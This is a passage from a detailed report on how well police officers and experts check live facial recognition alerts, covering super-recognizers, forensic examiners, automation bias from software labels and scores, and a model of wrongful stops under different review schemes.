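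Trying harder does not reliably improve accuracy either. Bobak and colleagues promised 20 volunteers an extra pound for every ten percentage points they scored above chance. On the Glasgow test, these volunteers were no more accurate overall than an unpaid group, but they were more inclined to answer "same person". On a harder test, the money may have helped slightly. An officer who is keen to find wanted people might also be more inclined to see a match, which would increase both correct and wrongful stops.

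### Time pressure, poor images and ethnicity

According to *Understanding face matching*, time pressure, long sessions and lack of sleep mainly make people worse at seeing that two faces are different. People still recognize true matches about as well as before. In live facial recognition, mistaking two people for the same person is the worse error because it leads to wrongful stops. An adjudicator may face both a hurried decision and a long shift, as at Stratford.

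Poor images also reduce accuracy. Even with well-lit, full-face photographs, people make errors up to 20 per cent of the time, and *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (2017) cites several studies in which degraded pictures led to more errors. The photographs in most experiments are much better than those the police work with. Edakoth's volunteers saw people who faced the camera with neutral expressions against a plain background, whereas a street camera catches people as they walk, perhaps looking down or half turned away.

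People generally make more mistakes when matching or remembering faces of an ethnic group other than their own. The 2015 passport study is an exception. White and colleagues had not designed the experiment to test for this effect, but when they went back over their data, they found that participants had been right on 52 per cent of the lists for non-Caucasian faces and 48 per cent of those for Caucasian faces.

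Their tentative explanation is that about three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had more Caucasian faces to choose from and found closer lookalikes. If so, the ethnic make-up of a watchlist matters as well as the ethnicity of the officer. When a group has many entries on the list, false alerts for passers-by from that group would be more convincing, and officers from other groups might find them even harder to reject. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with real alerts.

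### From the laboratory to the street

The error rate of more than 50 per cent from 2015 comes from lists of eight faces, which resemble a retrospective search. An adjudicator of a live alert usually has one pair to judge, so that rate should not be applied directly to live alerts. A single pair is often easier. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people were right 84 per cent of the time with single pairs and 66 per cent with lists of ten. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found almost no difference (79 per cent for pairs and 82 per cent for lists). Edakoth's figures are therefore a better starting point, although they come from good photographs and unhurried volunteers.

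How often alerts are correct may also affect how well officers judge them. In most experiments half of the pairs match, but at a border nearly everyone carries their own passport. In the 2020 study *You shall not pass*, people made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that people miss a quarter of mismatches when half of the pairs are mismatches, but nearly half when only one pair in ten is. However, two of the studies discussed in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (2026) found no significant difference in performance.

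Most of the alerts that police checked in the London trials were false, so this effect should have made officers more inclined to reject them. As thresholds rise and software improves, a larger share of alerts should be correct. Officers would then, like border staff, see mostly genuine matches and have to notice the rare mismatch.

In experiments, seeing someone in person, as an officer on the street can, has given no large advantage in matching faces. *Face morphing attacks* compares four studies of live matching, in which overall accuracy ranged from 67 per cent in the supermarket to about 84 per cent, roughly what people achieve with photographs. But these experiments test only face matching. An officer who walks up to someone may also notice their height, a scar or an obvious difference in age, and can wait for a better view before speaking to them. That helps only if the officer is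 willing to walk away. At Romford, street officers with handheld devices could see the person in front of them, and three of the five people they decided to stop were not on the watchlist.

In London, police wrongly stopped 14 people flagged by the software and rejected 16 other alerts. Even if all 16 rejections were right, police stopped 47 per cent of the people wrongly flagged (14 of 30), excluding four who disappeared into the crowd. That is more than double the 21 per cent of false matches that Edakoth's volunteers accepted in the hardest band. The comparison is rough because the officers had worse pictures and less time, they knew that the software had signalled a match, and some stops went ahead despite doubts in the van.

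## Are super-recognizers and facial examiners better at checking matches?

Practice does little for ordinary reviewers, so a police force might do better to choose people who are already unusually good at comparing faces. Super-recognizers have an exceptional natural ability to recognize or match faces. Facial examiners are specialists who have learned to compare faces slowly, feature by feature, often for use in court. Both groups clearly outperform ordinary reviewers in tests, but they make different mistakes, which matters when an adjudicator has only seconds to judge an alert.

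### How researchers and police find super-recognizers

Police began using super-recognizers before researchers had agreed on how to identify them. After the London riots of August 2011, the Metropolitan Police had more than 200,000 hours of mostly poor-quality CCTV footage to search. *CCTV And The Super recognisers* (Davis, 2020) reports that 20 officers who had taken face recognition tests that April identified 600 rioters, and that one officer identified 190 of them. The facial recognition software of the time identified one rioter. These numbers show how productive such officers can be, but not how often they named the wrong person. The officers may also have already known some of the rioters.

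The Met later set up a super-recognizer unit, and forces in Thames Valley, Queensland and Berlin have also recruited such officers. In the London live facial recognition trials, super-recognizers appear to have worked mainly on the street and not as adjudicators, so the trials provide little evidence of how well they would judge alerts.

The most widely used test is the long form of the Cambridge Face Memory Test. People memorize six men's faces and then try to pick them out in 102 trials, with pictures that become harder to recognize. Researchers disagree about what score makes someone a super-recognizer. Ramon and Vowels (2026), in *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, require at least 85. The stricter standard in *Selecting police super-recognisers* (Dunn, Towler and colleagues, 2023) works out at about 89, so a score of 87 would meet the first standard but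 not this one. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, use the average of about 95 that super-recognizers scored in earlier research.

Researchers also disagree about which abilities to test. An adjudicator compares two pictures on a screen and does not have to remember a face, so a memory test may overlook people who would be good at the job. Some studies have used only a memory test, while others have required high scores on several tests of memory and matching. According to Ramon and Vowels, one influential study from 2018 accepted anyone who had scored above average on any test in the super-recognizer literature.

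Even careful screening can select people who do not perform consistently. Curley and colleagues cite a study of 30 police officers already classed as super-recognizers. Only three were consistently better than average on three difficult matching tests. They also describe a test of four members of the Met's unit, who collectively outperformed the comparison group. However, none of the four reached the usual threshold for a super-recognizer, and each scored below at least one ordinary participant.

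### What a police force gains by selecting them

Dunn and colleagues followed a selection process from start to finish at the New South Wales Police Force in Australia. The force invited about 17,000 staff to take three online tests, and roughly 1,600 completed all of them. The researchers then applied two standards. To meet the strict one, a person had to score at least 1.7 standard deviations above the public average (roughly the top 5 per cent) on every test. The weaker one applied the same threshold to their average across the three tests. Fifteen people met the strict standard, and 54, including those 15, met the weaker one.

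Thirty-eight of the 54, including 11 from the strict group, came to a laboratory for ten more tests. On the face-matching tests, the whole group did 22 per cent better than students and the strict group 28 per cent better. On the passport search described earlier, the whole group scored 65 per cent and the strict group 73 per cent, compared with about 45 per cent for students and 69 per cent for facial examiners, and nobody got everything right.

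At the follow-up, 12 of the 38 no longer reached the 1.7 cut-off for either memory or matching. Some decline was likely, because choosing the top scorers from a large group always includes a few people who scored above their usual level. All 11 in the strict group still performed well above average. A force that sets a high standard and tests people twice can therefore avoid choosing most of those who would later fall short, but fewer than one in 100 of the staff who finished the screening met that standard.

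The Australian tests used photographs from passports, selfies and similar sources. Ramon and Vowels tested whether the advantage carried over to real police material. In 2021 the Berlin Police invited all of its nearly 18,000 officers to take three laboratory tests and then five tests made from authentic police images and videos. To make the police tests difficult, their designers chose wrong answers from faces that a facial recognition program had mistaken for the right person, which is similar to how false alerts arise.

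Only 270 officers completed all eight tests, and 68 of them met the laboratory standard for super-recognizers. As a group, the 68 did better on every police test. A randomly chosen super-recognizer would outscore a randomly chosen officer from the comparison group roughly 62 times in 100 on the easiest test and about 83 times in 100 on the hardest. (These figures are converted from the published effect sizes and assume that scores follow a bell curve.) The gap with an average officer is probably wider, because the comparison group were volunteers who had completed all eight tests, and the force had already excluded 86 people who did badly on all three laboratory tests.

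Some officers who failed the laboratory standard did very well on the police tests. Ramon and Vowels conclude that forces should choose people for particular jobs by testing them on those jobs. The argument is sensible, though Ramon has an interest in it as an adviser to the Berlin Police and co-developer of its tests. By the same reasoning, a force choosing adjudicators should test them on pairs from real alerts, with a time limit, which none of these studies did.

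### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest comparison of the two kinds of expert. It used a proficiency test that forensic institutes set for their own staff, with 20 difficult pairs of photographs, 13 of the same person and 7 of different people. The participants were 16 facial examiners, 37 super-recognizers and 106 novices, of whom 65 were Met officers with no professional experience of comparing faces. Nineteen forensic laboratories also submitted team answers, and the researchers ran the pairs through ten facial recognition programs.

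Participants rated each pair on a scale from −5 (extremely strong support for different people) to 5 (extremely strong support for the same person), with 0 for "inconclusive". Towler and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that someone would rate a random pair showing the same person higher than a random pair showing different people. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Examiners scored 91 per cent, super-recognizers 88 per cent and the software 88 per cent, and the differences between these three were not significant. Novices scored 76 per cent.

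The experts used the scale very differently:

| | Super-recognizers | Facial examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for 20 pairs | 1.1 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Leaning | Towards "same person" | None |
| "Inconclusive" answers | 0.3% | 9.1% |
| Share of errors that were "same person" ratings of 4 or 5 | 31.8% | 0% |

When super-recognizers were wrong, they were often certain that two different people were the same person. Examiners' mistakes clustered near the middle of the scale, and they tended to answer "inconclusive" on the pairs that super-recognizers were likely to get wrong. Examiners may be more cautious because they know that a false match can lead to a wrongful conviction. But working for the police does not seem to make people careful on its own, since the seven police super-recognizers in the study leaned further towards "same person" than the civilians did.

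The examiners made no confident false matches, but the test included only seven pairs of different people, so this result is based on 112 judgements. Examiners could use their laboratories' normal tools and procedures, which partly explains why they took so long.

Another test shows more directly how much the two groups depend on time. When people saw each pair of faces for two seconds, super-recognizers were highly accurate, while examiners did no better than students. With 30 seconds, examiners did better than students, and in Dunn and colleagues' experiment the examiners were as accurate as the police super-recognizers. Towler and colleagues suggest that super-recognizers rely on the fast, automatic process most people use to recognize someone they know, whereas examiners deliberately bypass it and compare individual features.

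### Which expert should judge a live alert?

An examiner's training helps little when an adjudicator has only two seconds to check a match. It does help when the adjudicator has half a minute, but by then the passer-by may be out of sight. Super-recognizers are much better suited to making these decisions quickly.

Towler and colleagues recommend super-recognizers for time-critical work such as border control, surveillance and searching for a face in a crowd. They argue that in these jobs missing a dangerous person is worse than making a false match, which further investigation can often correct quickly. In live facial recognition, however, police investigate further by stopping the person.

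Super-recognizers would not necessarily cause more wrongful stops than ordinary officers, because a reviewer who is very good at telling faces apart can lean towards "same person" and still accept fewer false matches than a less able colleague. The accuracy scores are not enough to tell whether they would, because the scores measure how well people rank the pairs, not where they draw the line between accepting and rejecting a match. To find out, a force would have to count how many false alerts its super-recognizers accepted.

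It might try to correct this tendency by telling adjudicators to accept a match only when they are very sure. That would work well for examiners, whose confidence is a fairly good guide to their accuracy. With super-recognizers, the rule would let through many of their worst mistakes, which they make with near-total confidence. Training might make them more cautious, but Towler and colleagues say researchers have not yet established whether it does.

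Retrospective searches allow more time than live alerts, so a force can use both kinds of expert. Towler and colleagues propose that super-recognizers screen the software's list of candidates and pass likely matches to examiners for an independent comparison. A similar approach might work for live alerts if officers kept the person in view while someone made a slower comparison, but in London, street teams asked to do this tended to stop the person instead.

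### Combining several judgements

The forensic laboratories scored 97 per cent in the proficiency test, higher than any group of individuals. Their answers came from teams of two to seven people, including examiners, super-recognizers and other staff. Towler and colleagues did not know how the teams had reached their decisions, so they tested whether simply combining separate judgements could explain the result. They put individual experts into random groups of two or three and averaged their ratings. These groups were about as accurate as the laboratories, although their members had never consulted each other.

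Averaging helps because people make different mistakes, so one person's better judgement often offsets another's error. Combining people's judgements with software worked better still, with accuracy between 92 and 99 per cent. When pairs of images showed the same person, people and software tended to give similar rankings of how alike they looked. When the pairs showed different people, the more alike the software rated them, the less alike people tended to rate them.

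This finding comes from seven pairs, and it conflicts with Edakoth and colleagues' results from a larger set of software errors that is closer to real alerts. In that set, higher-scoring false matches were harder to spot. If the finding from the seven pairs held for live alerts, false alerts would be easy for people to spot.

An adjudicator would probably gain less from the software's score than the experts in the test did, because the threshold has already removed the low-scoring pairs. The averaging also depended on people rating the pairs independently, and an adjudicator who has already seen the score may not do that.

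Police could more easily average the ratings of two adjudicators who judge the pair separately, and send a team only if the average was high enough. A strong doubt could then outweigh a weak yes, but one adjudicator's doubt wouldn't automatically stop police from sending a team, as it would if both had to agree. In London, by contrast, one adjudicator who believes the match can prompt a stop.

### Does outside information bias the comparison?

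Curley and colleagues tested how knowing someone else's verdict affects a reviewer. They recruited 195 people online and showed each 36 five-second videos of a man walking along a corridor. After most videos, participants read that a super-recognizer had judged the next picture a match or a non-match. The researchers made up these verdicts, which were right half the time. After the rest, participants read that no super-recognizer had seen the material. Each time, they then saw the picture and gave their own answer.

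| What participants read | Wrongly accepted a different man | Failed to recognize the same man |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 21% | 18% |
| "Match" | 25% | 16% |
| "No match" | 17% | 25% |

The supposed expert's opinion swayed people, most clearly when it was "no match", which led them to reject more pictures whether or not rejection was right. A "match" opinion, which is more like an alert, raised false acceptances by only about three percentage points compared with no opinion, and that difference was not statistically significant. Sharper video improved accuracy slightly but did not stop the opinion from swaying people.

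Curley and colleagues also report that participants with better face recognition scores were just as easily influenced. This is little evidence about super-recognizers, because only one participant met the study's cut-off. Memory test scores also did not predict overall accuracy in the experiment, so the test may not have measured the skill the task required.

The experiment did not test other case information, such as the seriousness of the alleged offence. Such information could matter more to an adjudicator, who may learn why the police want someone while still comparing the faces. In South Wales, some operators took the offence into account. Research on other forensic evidence gives reason for concern. Curley and colleagues cite a review of 29 studies in 14 disciplines that found confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one already expects.

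They recommend a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner studies the unclear image from the scene and records its features before seeing the clear picture of the suspect. If a second examiner checks the result, they aren't told the first examiner's answer. Recording features would take too long for a live alert, but a force could still hide the reason for the watchlist entry until the adjudicator had accepted the match, and then show it to the officers who need it to approach the person safely.

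### The Forensic Science Regulator's objection

The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales. The facial comparison section of its *Annual Report 2018* says that anyone offering facial comparison as evidence should validate their method, including its scientific basis, whether others can reproduce the results, and how often it wrongly includes or excludes someone. It adds that showing the method "appears to work" in the hands of the people validating it is not enough. The section does not mention super-recognizers, but they would clearly have difficulty meeting these requirements.

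The report also warns against most methods that do not rely on the shapes of individual facial features, at least for images such as CCTV. Examiners can describe a feature-by-feature procedure and explain which details led to their conclusion. A super-recognizer who judges a face in two seconds may have no procedure to describe, even if the judgement is accurate.

At the time, the Regulator could do little to enforce these standards. Gillian Tully, then the Regulator, agreed in evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Work of the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator*, 2019) that organizations could ultimately ignore her. The Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 gave the post statutory powers and a duty to publish a code of practice, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance on the Act. That code, *Forensic science activities statutory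 code of practice*, lists valid methods and initial and continuing tests of staff competence among the main elements of quality management. The Justice Gap's *Former regulator warns of miscarriages of justice* quotes Tully, after she had left the post, as saying that, as far as she knew, no organization interpreting CCTV images had met the quality standards.

Researchers have since answered part of the objection. The Sydney and Berlin studies show how a force can test whether its super-recognizers are competent, and the proficiency test measured super-recognizers' mistakes alongside those of practising examiners. But all of these results come from tests, so the error rate of police super-recognizers judging live alerts remains unknown. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not evaluate anyone on the job, and Ramon and Vowels call for long-term studies of officers at work.

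## Does the computer's suggestion sway the person checking it?

In most of the experiments described so far, people compared two faces without knowing whether software had rated them as similar. An adjudicator knows that it has, and may see a match partly for that reason. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion even when it conflicts with what one sees.

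Experiments have found clear evidence that a computer's suggestion can make reviewers more likely to answer "same person", whatever the faces look like, and that reviewers sometimes ignore correct suggestions. They have found little evidence that suggestions make reviewers worse at telling true matches from false ones, which could happen if a suggestion drew attention away from the faces.

### Telling a lean from a loss of ability

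Researchers separate the two kinds of influence with signal detection theory, which starts from the shares of true and false matches that a reviewer accepts. Suppose a reviewer working without software accepts 80 of 100 true matches and 20 of 100 false ones. The table shows two ways a suggestion could change these rates.

| | True matches accepted | False matches accepted | Sensitivity | Criterion |
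|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Reviewer leans towards "same" | 89 of 100 | 33 of 100 | 1.7 | −0.4 |
| Reviewer is worse at telling pairs apart | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 1.0 | 0 |

To get the last two columns, researchers convert each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Eighty per cent becomes 0.84 and 20 per cent becomes −0.84. Sensitivity is the difference between the two numbers, here 1.68. The criterion, which measures response bias, is their average with the sign reversed, here zero. A negative criterion means the reviewer tends to answer "same".

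Both kinds of influence increase wrongful stops, so a police force could not tell which one was at work by counting those stops. But a reviewer who leans towards "same" also finds more of the wanted people, and can correct the lean by demanding a closer likeness. A reviewer who has become worse at telling pairs apart wrongly matches more people and also misses more of the wanted ones, and a stricter standard would not fix that.

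### What a "same person" label does

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) imitated the screens used by staff who supervise automatic passport gates. In each of three experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. Every pair had a label reading "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, 60 per cent of the labels were right, 20 per cent were wrong and the rest were "unresolved".

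The first group was told to ignore the labels but still did better when the labels were right. The second group knew that most labels were correct and had to check each pair carefully. These students accepted 52 per cent of the false matches labelled "same", compared with 31 per cent of those labelled "unresolved".

The third experiment was designed to build up trust in the labels. The students saw no wrong labels until the last of three blocks, and in the first block they learned after each answer whether it was right. Once wrong labels appeared, accuracy on pairs of different people was 39 percentage points lower with a wrong label than with a correct one. That figure is very uncertain because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of this kind, for a total of 30 judgements.

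Fysh and Bindemann suggested that these students might have been attending to the labels instead of the faces. If so, their sensitivity should have fallen. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 volunteers, excluding from the analysis 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The rest judged 12 difficult pairs. Some saw no label, while others read that a computer or a person had already judged each pair. The researchers labelled each pair "same" for half of these volunteers and "different" for the other half, so the labels carried no information.

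People required clearly less likeness to judge two faces the same with a "same" label (criterion 0.05) than with a "different" one (0.27). Sensitivity, or how well they told matching faces from non-matching ones, was 1.24 with a "same" label and 1.38 with a "different" one, compared with 1.39 for people who saw no label. These differences were small enough to be chance. The labels therefore affected the criterion more than sensitivity, although a small loss of sensitivity remains possible.

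Grouped by label, the averages from Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment fit this account. Compared with an "unresolved" label, a "same" label raised acceptance of true matches from 74 to 85 per cent. It also raised acceptance of false matches from 31 to 52 per cent. Sensitivity, which measures how well people tell true matches from false ones, was therefore about 1.1 with "unresolved" and 1.0 with "same". The criterion, which measures how much evidence people need before accepting a match, was almost half a unit lower with "same".

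The next table compares how often people accepted false matches under each label. It includes a face mask experiment from *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022).

| False matches accepted | No verdict | Labelled "same" | Labelled "different" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann, told to ignore labels | 37% | 39% | 31% |
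| Fysh and Bindemann, told to check labels | 31% | 52% | 30% |
| Howard and colleagues | 19% | 25% | 17% |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 14% | 21% | 16% |
| Barragan and colleagues, one face masked | Not tested | 33% | 13% |

A "same" label raised the share of false matches that people accepted by between two and 21 percentage points. The increase was six or seven points in the two larger experiments without masks, and that is probably a better guide than either extreme.

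In Howard and colleagues' experiment, labels attributed to a person had almost exactly the same effect as labels attributed to a computer, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's ability to identify someone than the computer's. In the Home Office's two-person review at ports, the second reviewer sees a match only after the software and a colleague have both accepted it, and so may catch fewer false alerts than an independent reviewer would.

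### Harder comparisons and unchanged confidence

The experiment by Barragan and colleagues is the most relevant to poor camera images. The researchers covered the lower half of one face in each pair with a digital mask and compared the results with those for uncovered faces. Masks cut accuracy from about 80 per cent to between 63 and 70 per cent. They also more than doubled the influence of the labels, as the gap between the criteria for the "same" and "different" labels grew from 0.21 to 0.45.

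The reviewers were equally confident with and without masks, averaging 1.88 in both cases on a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain"). They apparently did not notice that they were relying more on the computer. If the same is true of adjudicators, a supervisor could not detect the problem by asking them how sure they are. A blurred face or one turned away from the camera might have the same effect as a mask, since it also leaves less to compare, but this experiment did not test that.

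None of these experiments involved police officers or live alerts, and no later one appears to have either. The participants were students or members of the public, and nobody was stopped or missed because of their answers. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* suggests that officials who know the consequences of a mistake might be less biased, and calls for a study with police and border staff. White and colleagues tested passport officers who used such software every day, but measured their accuracy on the lists it produced, not how far it had swayed them.

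### People also overrule correct software

In experiments, people checking the software's answers are usually less accurate than they would be if they simply deferred to it, because they reject correct answers as well as accepting wrong ones. The psychologists Daniel Carragher and Peter Hancock showed this in five experiments published in 2023. They used the results of a real facial recognition program but added a few errors for people to catch.

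In a follow-up, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people judged 40 pairs of faces alone and another 40 with the software's answer on the screen. They knew the software was right 95 per cent of the time. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, ran a similar test with 129 people in which the faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds.

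| Average accuracy | People alone | People with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of the 2023 experiments, 101 people | 76% | 85% | 98% |
| *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 160 people | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Hua and colleagues, 129 people | 65% | 79% | 92% |

The software helped people in every experiment, but they would have done better by copying its answers. Many seem to have expected this, as 127 of the 160 people in the follow-up predicted that they would score below 95 per cent even with help.

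Distrust explains part of the gap. People who said they trusted the software typically gained 10 percentage points from it, compared with about six for those who did not. Participants' confidence in their own ability was unrelated to how well they matched faces, so the people most inclined to overrule the software were not necessarily the ones who should have.

People overrule software even when it makes no mistakes. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Londoners judged 160 pairs of faces with the help of a program that was right about every one. They knew it had been more than 99.9 per cent accurate in earlier tests, yet none got every pair right. Those who were better at matching faces without help also made better use of the advice, which is another reason to select adjudicators for ability.

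These results don't show that police should leave decisions about live alerts to the software. In the experiments, the software could label a pair "same" or "different", and copying it meant rejecting most of the false matches. At a deployment, the adjudicator sees only the pairs that the software has matched, so copying it would mean stopping everyone it flagged. Officers improve on that whenever they reject a false alert, but if they distrust the software, they may also reject correct alerts and let wanted people go.

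Whether deferring to an alert does harm depends on how often alerts are right. If nine in ten are correct, the person checking can sensibly accept a match on a weaker likeness. In the London trials, most of the alerts that police checked were false, so an alert was a poor reason to lean towards deciding that the faces matched.

### Telling reviewers the error rate

Barragan and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 497 people, to test whether a warning would weaken the effect of the labels. Some of those judging masked faces were told that the software was right 65 per cent of the time, and others that it was right 95 per cent of the time, but it was actually right half the time. The gap between the criteria people applied to faces labelled "same" and those labelled "different" was 0.16 in the 65 per cent group and 0.25 in the 95 per cent group. In the first experiment, where people had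 no accuracy figure, the gap was 0.45. The researchers conclude that making reviewers aware of errors can reduce the bias.

This is less encouraging for live alerts than it sounds. People who knew the supposed error rate still accepted 29 or 32 per cent of the false matches labelled "same", compared with 33 per cent in the first experiment. Most of the improvement came from pairs labelled "different", a label that adjudicators never receive. People became less willing to follow that label and accepted more false matches than before. The two experiments also used different volunteers, so even the small reduction for "same" labels may be due to chance.

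Participants in experiments by Carragher, Hancock and their colleagues knew how accurate the software was, but still followed some of its mistakes and rejected some of its correct answers. A police force should tell adjudicators how often alerts are wrong, but there is little reason to expect this alone to prevent many wrongful stops.

### Hiding the score

Studies of the effect of similarity scores have had mixed results. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, 149 people compared a picture of a supposed offender with three candidates. They thought the candidate with a high score looked most like the offender, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random.

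Naser and colleagues had 180 people memorize a face and look for it in lists of 50 faces. Some saw similarity percentages, some saw none, and some saw percentages but were told to ignore them. Overall, the percentages made no significant difference to accuracy. When the faces appeared one at a time and the right person was absent, people picked a wrong face in 24 per cent of lists without percentages, 44 per cent with them and 52 per cent when told to ignore them. Each of these groups had only 20 people, and the pattern was not statistically significant. Still, it suggests that telling officers to disregard a visible score, as trainers did in South Wales, may not work.

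The experiment with Londoners suggests the opposite. One group of 54 saw the software's similarity score for each pair of faces, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". The groups were equally good at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but people who saw only the verdict were more inclined to answer "match". People who saw scores gave less weight to the software when a score was close to the threshold between "match" and "mismatch", while the others treated every verdict as equally reliable.

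Nine in ten of the pairs were true matches, which probably encouraged everyone to answer "match". A third group, working without software help, favored that answer about as much as the group that saw only verdicts. The scores therefore seem to have counteracted an existing tendency to answer "match".

These findings are compatible because random scores can only mislead, while real ones help indicate how likely a match is. Hiding a real score makes the adjudicator's opinion more independent but withholds useful evidence. A force could still use the score without showing it to the adjudicator, by setting a higher threshold or by combining the score with the adjudicator's rating afterwards.

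### Judging before seeing the answer

Combining separate ratings works well if the person and the software are about equally accurate. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged each of 73 people's ratings of 84 pairs of faces with a program's scores. The program alone scored 94.7 per cent on the ranking measure used in the examiners' proficiency test. Adding a person's ratings generally raised the score if that person scored no more than about nine points below the program. Adding ratings from much less accurate people lowered it, and about a quarter of all person-program pairings scored below the program alone.

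In this arrangement the person never sees the software's answer, and a formula makes the final decision. Letting people see the answer and then reconsider is riskier. Hua and colleagues asked people for a first judgement, then showed them the software's answer and let them change their judgement without seeing the faces again. On pairs that the software had got wrong, accuracy fell by 31 to 45 per cent of its original level because people abandoned correct answers. They changed their minds mostly when they had been unsure. Those who had been guessing switched to the software's answer on 30 per cent of pairs when it was right and 33 per cent when it was wrong.

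The experiment had no group that saw the software's answer from the start, so it does not show whether judging first helps. Recording the first judgement would at least let a force see how often officers changed their minds.

### Why a live alert gives the answer away

It is almost impossible for adjudicators to judge a live alert without first knowing the software's answer. They see only pairs that scored above the threshold, so they know the software found a match even if the exact score is hidden. In a laboratory, researchers can hide the software's answer because it could be either "same" or "different".

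The volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study did not have this information, and the researchers note that reviewers who do have it may catch fewer false matches. In the hardest band, officers responding to alerts may therefore accept more than the 21 per cent of false matches that the volunteers accepted.

Mixing known false alerts in with the real ones would give the adjudicator less reason to assume that an alert is correct. Suppose eight of the ten alerts at a deployment are correct. If the force adds ten planted pairs of different people, only eight of the 20 pairs the adjudicator sees are true matches, so an alert is more likely to be wrong than right. The force would also learn how often each adjudicator accepts a false match, without anyone being stopped as a result.

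Nobody appears to have tested this with live facial recognition. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment offers weak indirect support. Students who saw no wrong labels until the last block accepted more of them than students in the first experiment, who had seen wrong labels throughout. But the students in the first experiment had also been told to ignore the labels. The second experiment is a fairer comparison because it used the same instructions as the third, and the difference between those two was not significant. The feedback in the third experiment could also have increased trust in the labels.

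Planted alerts would be hard to use on the street. A wanted person may walk past in the seconds an officer spends checking one, and an officer with a handheld device might set off after a passer-by before learning that the alert was a test. Officers who knew that half the alerts were planted might also start rejecting real ones. It would be safer to try the method in training, where a force could also plant true matches. Officers would then find out when they had wrongly rejected someone, which they almost never learn on duty.

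## How much does a human check reduce wrongful stops?

The number of people police wrongly stop depends on how many alerts are false before review and on what share of those the reviewers accept. A careless reviewer whose alerts are nearly all correct can therefore cause fewer wrongful stops than a good reviewer whose alerts are mostly false.

A simple model combines these effects. Let p be the share of alerts that are correct, h the chance that a reviewer accepts a correct alert, and f the chance that the reviewer accepts a false one. If police stop everyone whose alert the reviewer accepts, the share of stops that are wrongful is:

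(1 − p)f / [(1 − p)f + ph]

The top line counts wrongful stops and the bottom line counts all stops.

### Wrongful stops per 100 alerts

Suppose p is 0.2, h is 0.9 and f is 0.5. These values are illustrative, although p and f are close to the figures from the London trials. Of 100 alerts, 20 are correct and 80 are false. The reviewer accepts 18 of the correct alerts and 40 of the false ones, so police make 58 stops, and 69 per cent of them are wrongful.

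Without the check, police would have stopped all 100 people, 80 of them wrongly. The check halves the number of wrongful stops but only reduces their share of all stops from 80 to 69 per cent, so the percentage alone understates the check's effect.

A force with two reviewers could require both to accept an alert before a stop, as the Home Office does at ports and as EU law requires for some uses of facial recognition. Or it could let either reviewer trigger a stop, as happened in practice at Romford. The table is based on the assumption that the two reviewers judge independently.

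| | Wrongful stops, p = 0.2 | Correct stops, p = 0.2 | Wrongful stops, p = 0.9 | Correct stops, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 80 | 20 | 10 | 90 |
| One reviewer | 40 | 18 | 5 | 81 |
| Both must agree | 20 | 16 | 2.5 | 73 |
| Either may act | 60 | 20 | 7.5 | 89 |

When p is 0.2, one reviewer prevents 40 wrongful stops and discards two correct alerts. When p is 0.9, the same reviewer prevents five wrongful stops and discards nine correct alerts. The reviewer is just as good in both cases, but most of their rejections in the second case are mistakes because almost all the alerts they review are correct.

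At p = 0.9, the check causes police to miss nearly two people on the watchlist for every wrongful stop it prevents. Whether the check is worthwhile depends largely on who is on the watchlist.

### Two reviewers looking at the same pictures

Two reviewers' errors are not independent, because both reviewers see the same two images. A bad camera angle or a close lookalike is likely to mislead both.

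Carragher and Hancock (2026), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, had 113 people rate the same 80 pairs of faces three times. The correlation between two people's ratings averaged 0.54, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. This overstates how much people share mistakes, because two people who are both usually right will also agree. Towler and colleagues provide a better measure from their proficiency test, because they calculated the correlation separately for pairs showing different people. It averaged 0.37 between facial examiners and super-recognizers. Experts who work in very different ways therefore tended to see a resemblance in the same pairs of strangers, although the test had only seven such pairs.

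Requiring both reviewers to agree prevents fewer wrongful stops when they struggle with the same faces. Suppose that 40 of the 80 false alerts involve close lookalikes, which each reviewer accepts 80 per cent of the time, and that each accepts the other 40 only 20 per cent of the time. Each reviewer still accepts half of the false alerts, but both now accept about 27, rather than the 20 expected if their mistakes were independent. The correlation between their answers is 0.36, close to what Towler and colleagues found. If one reviewer's acceptance is enough for a stop, there are 53 wrongful stops instead of 60.

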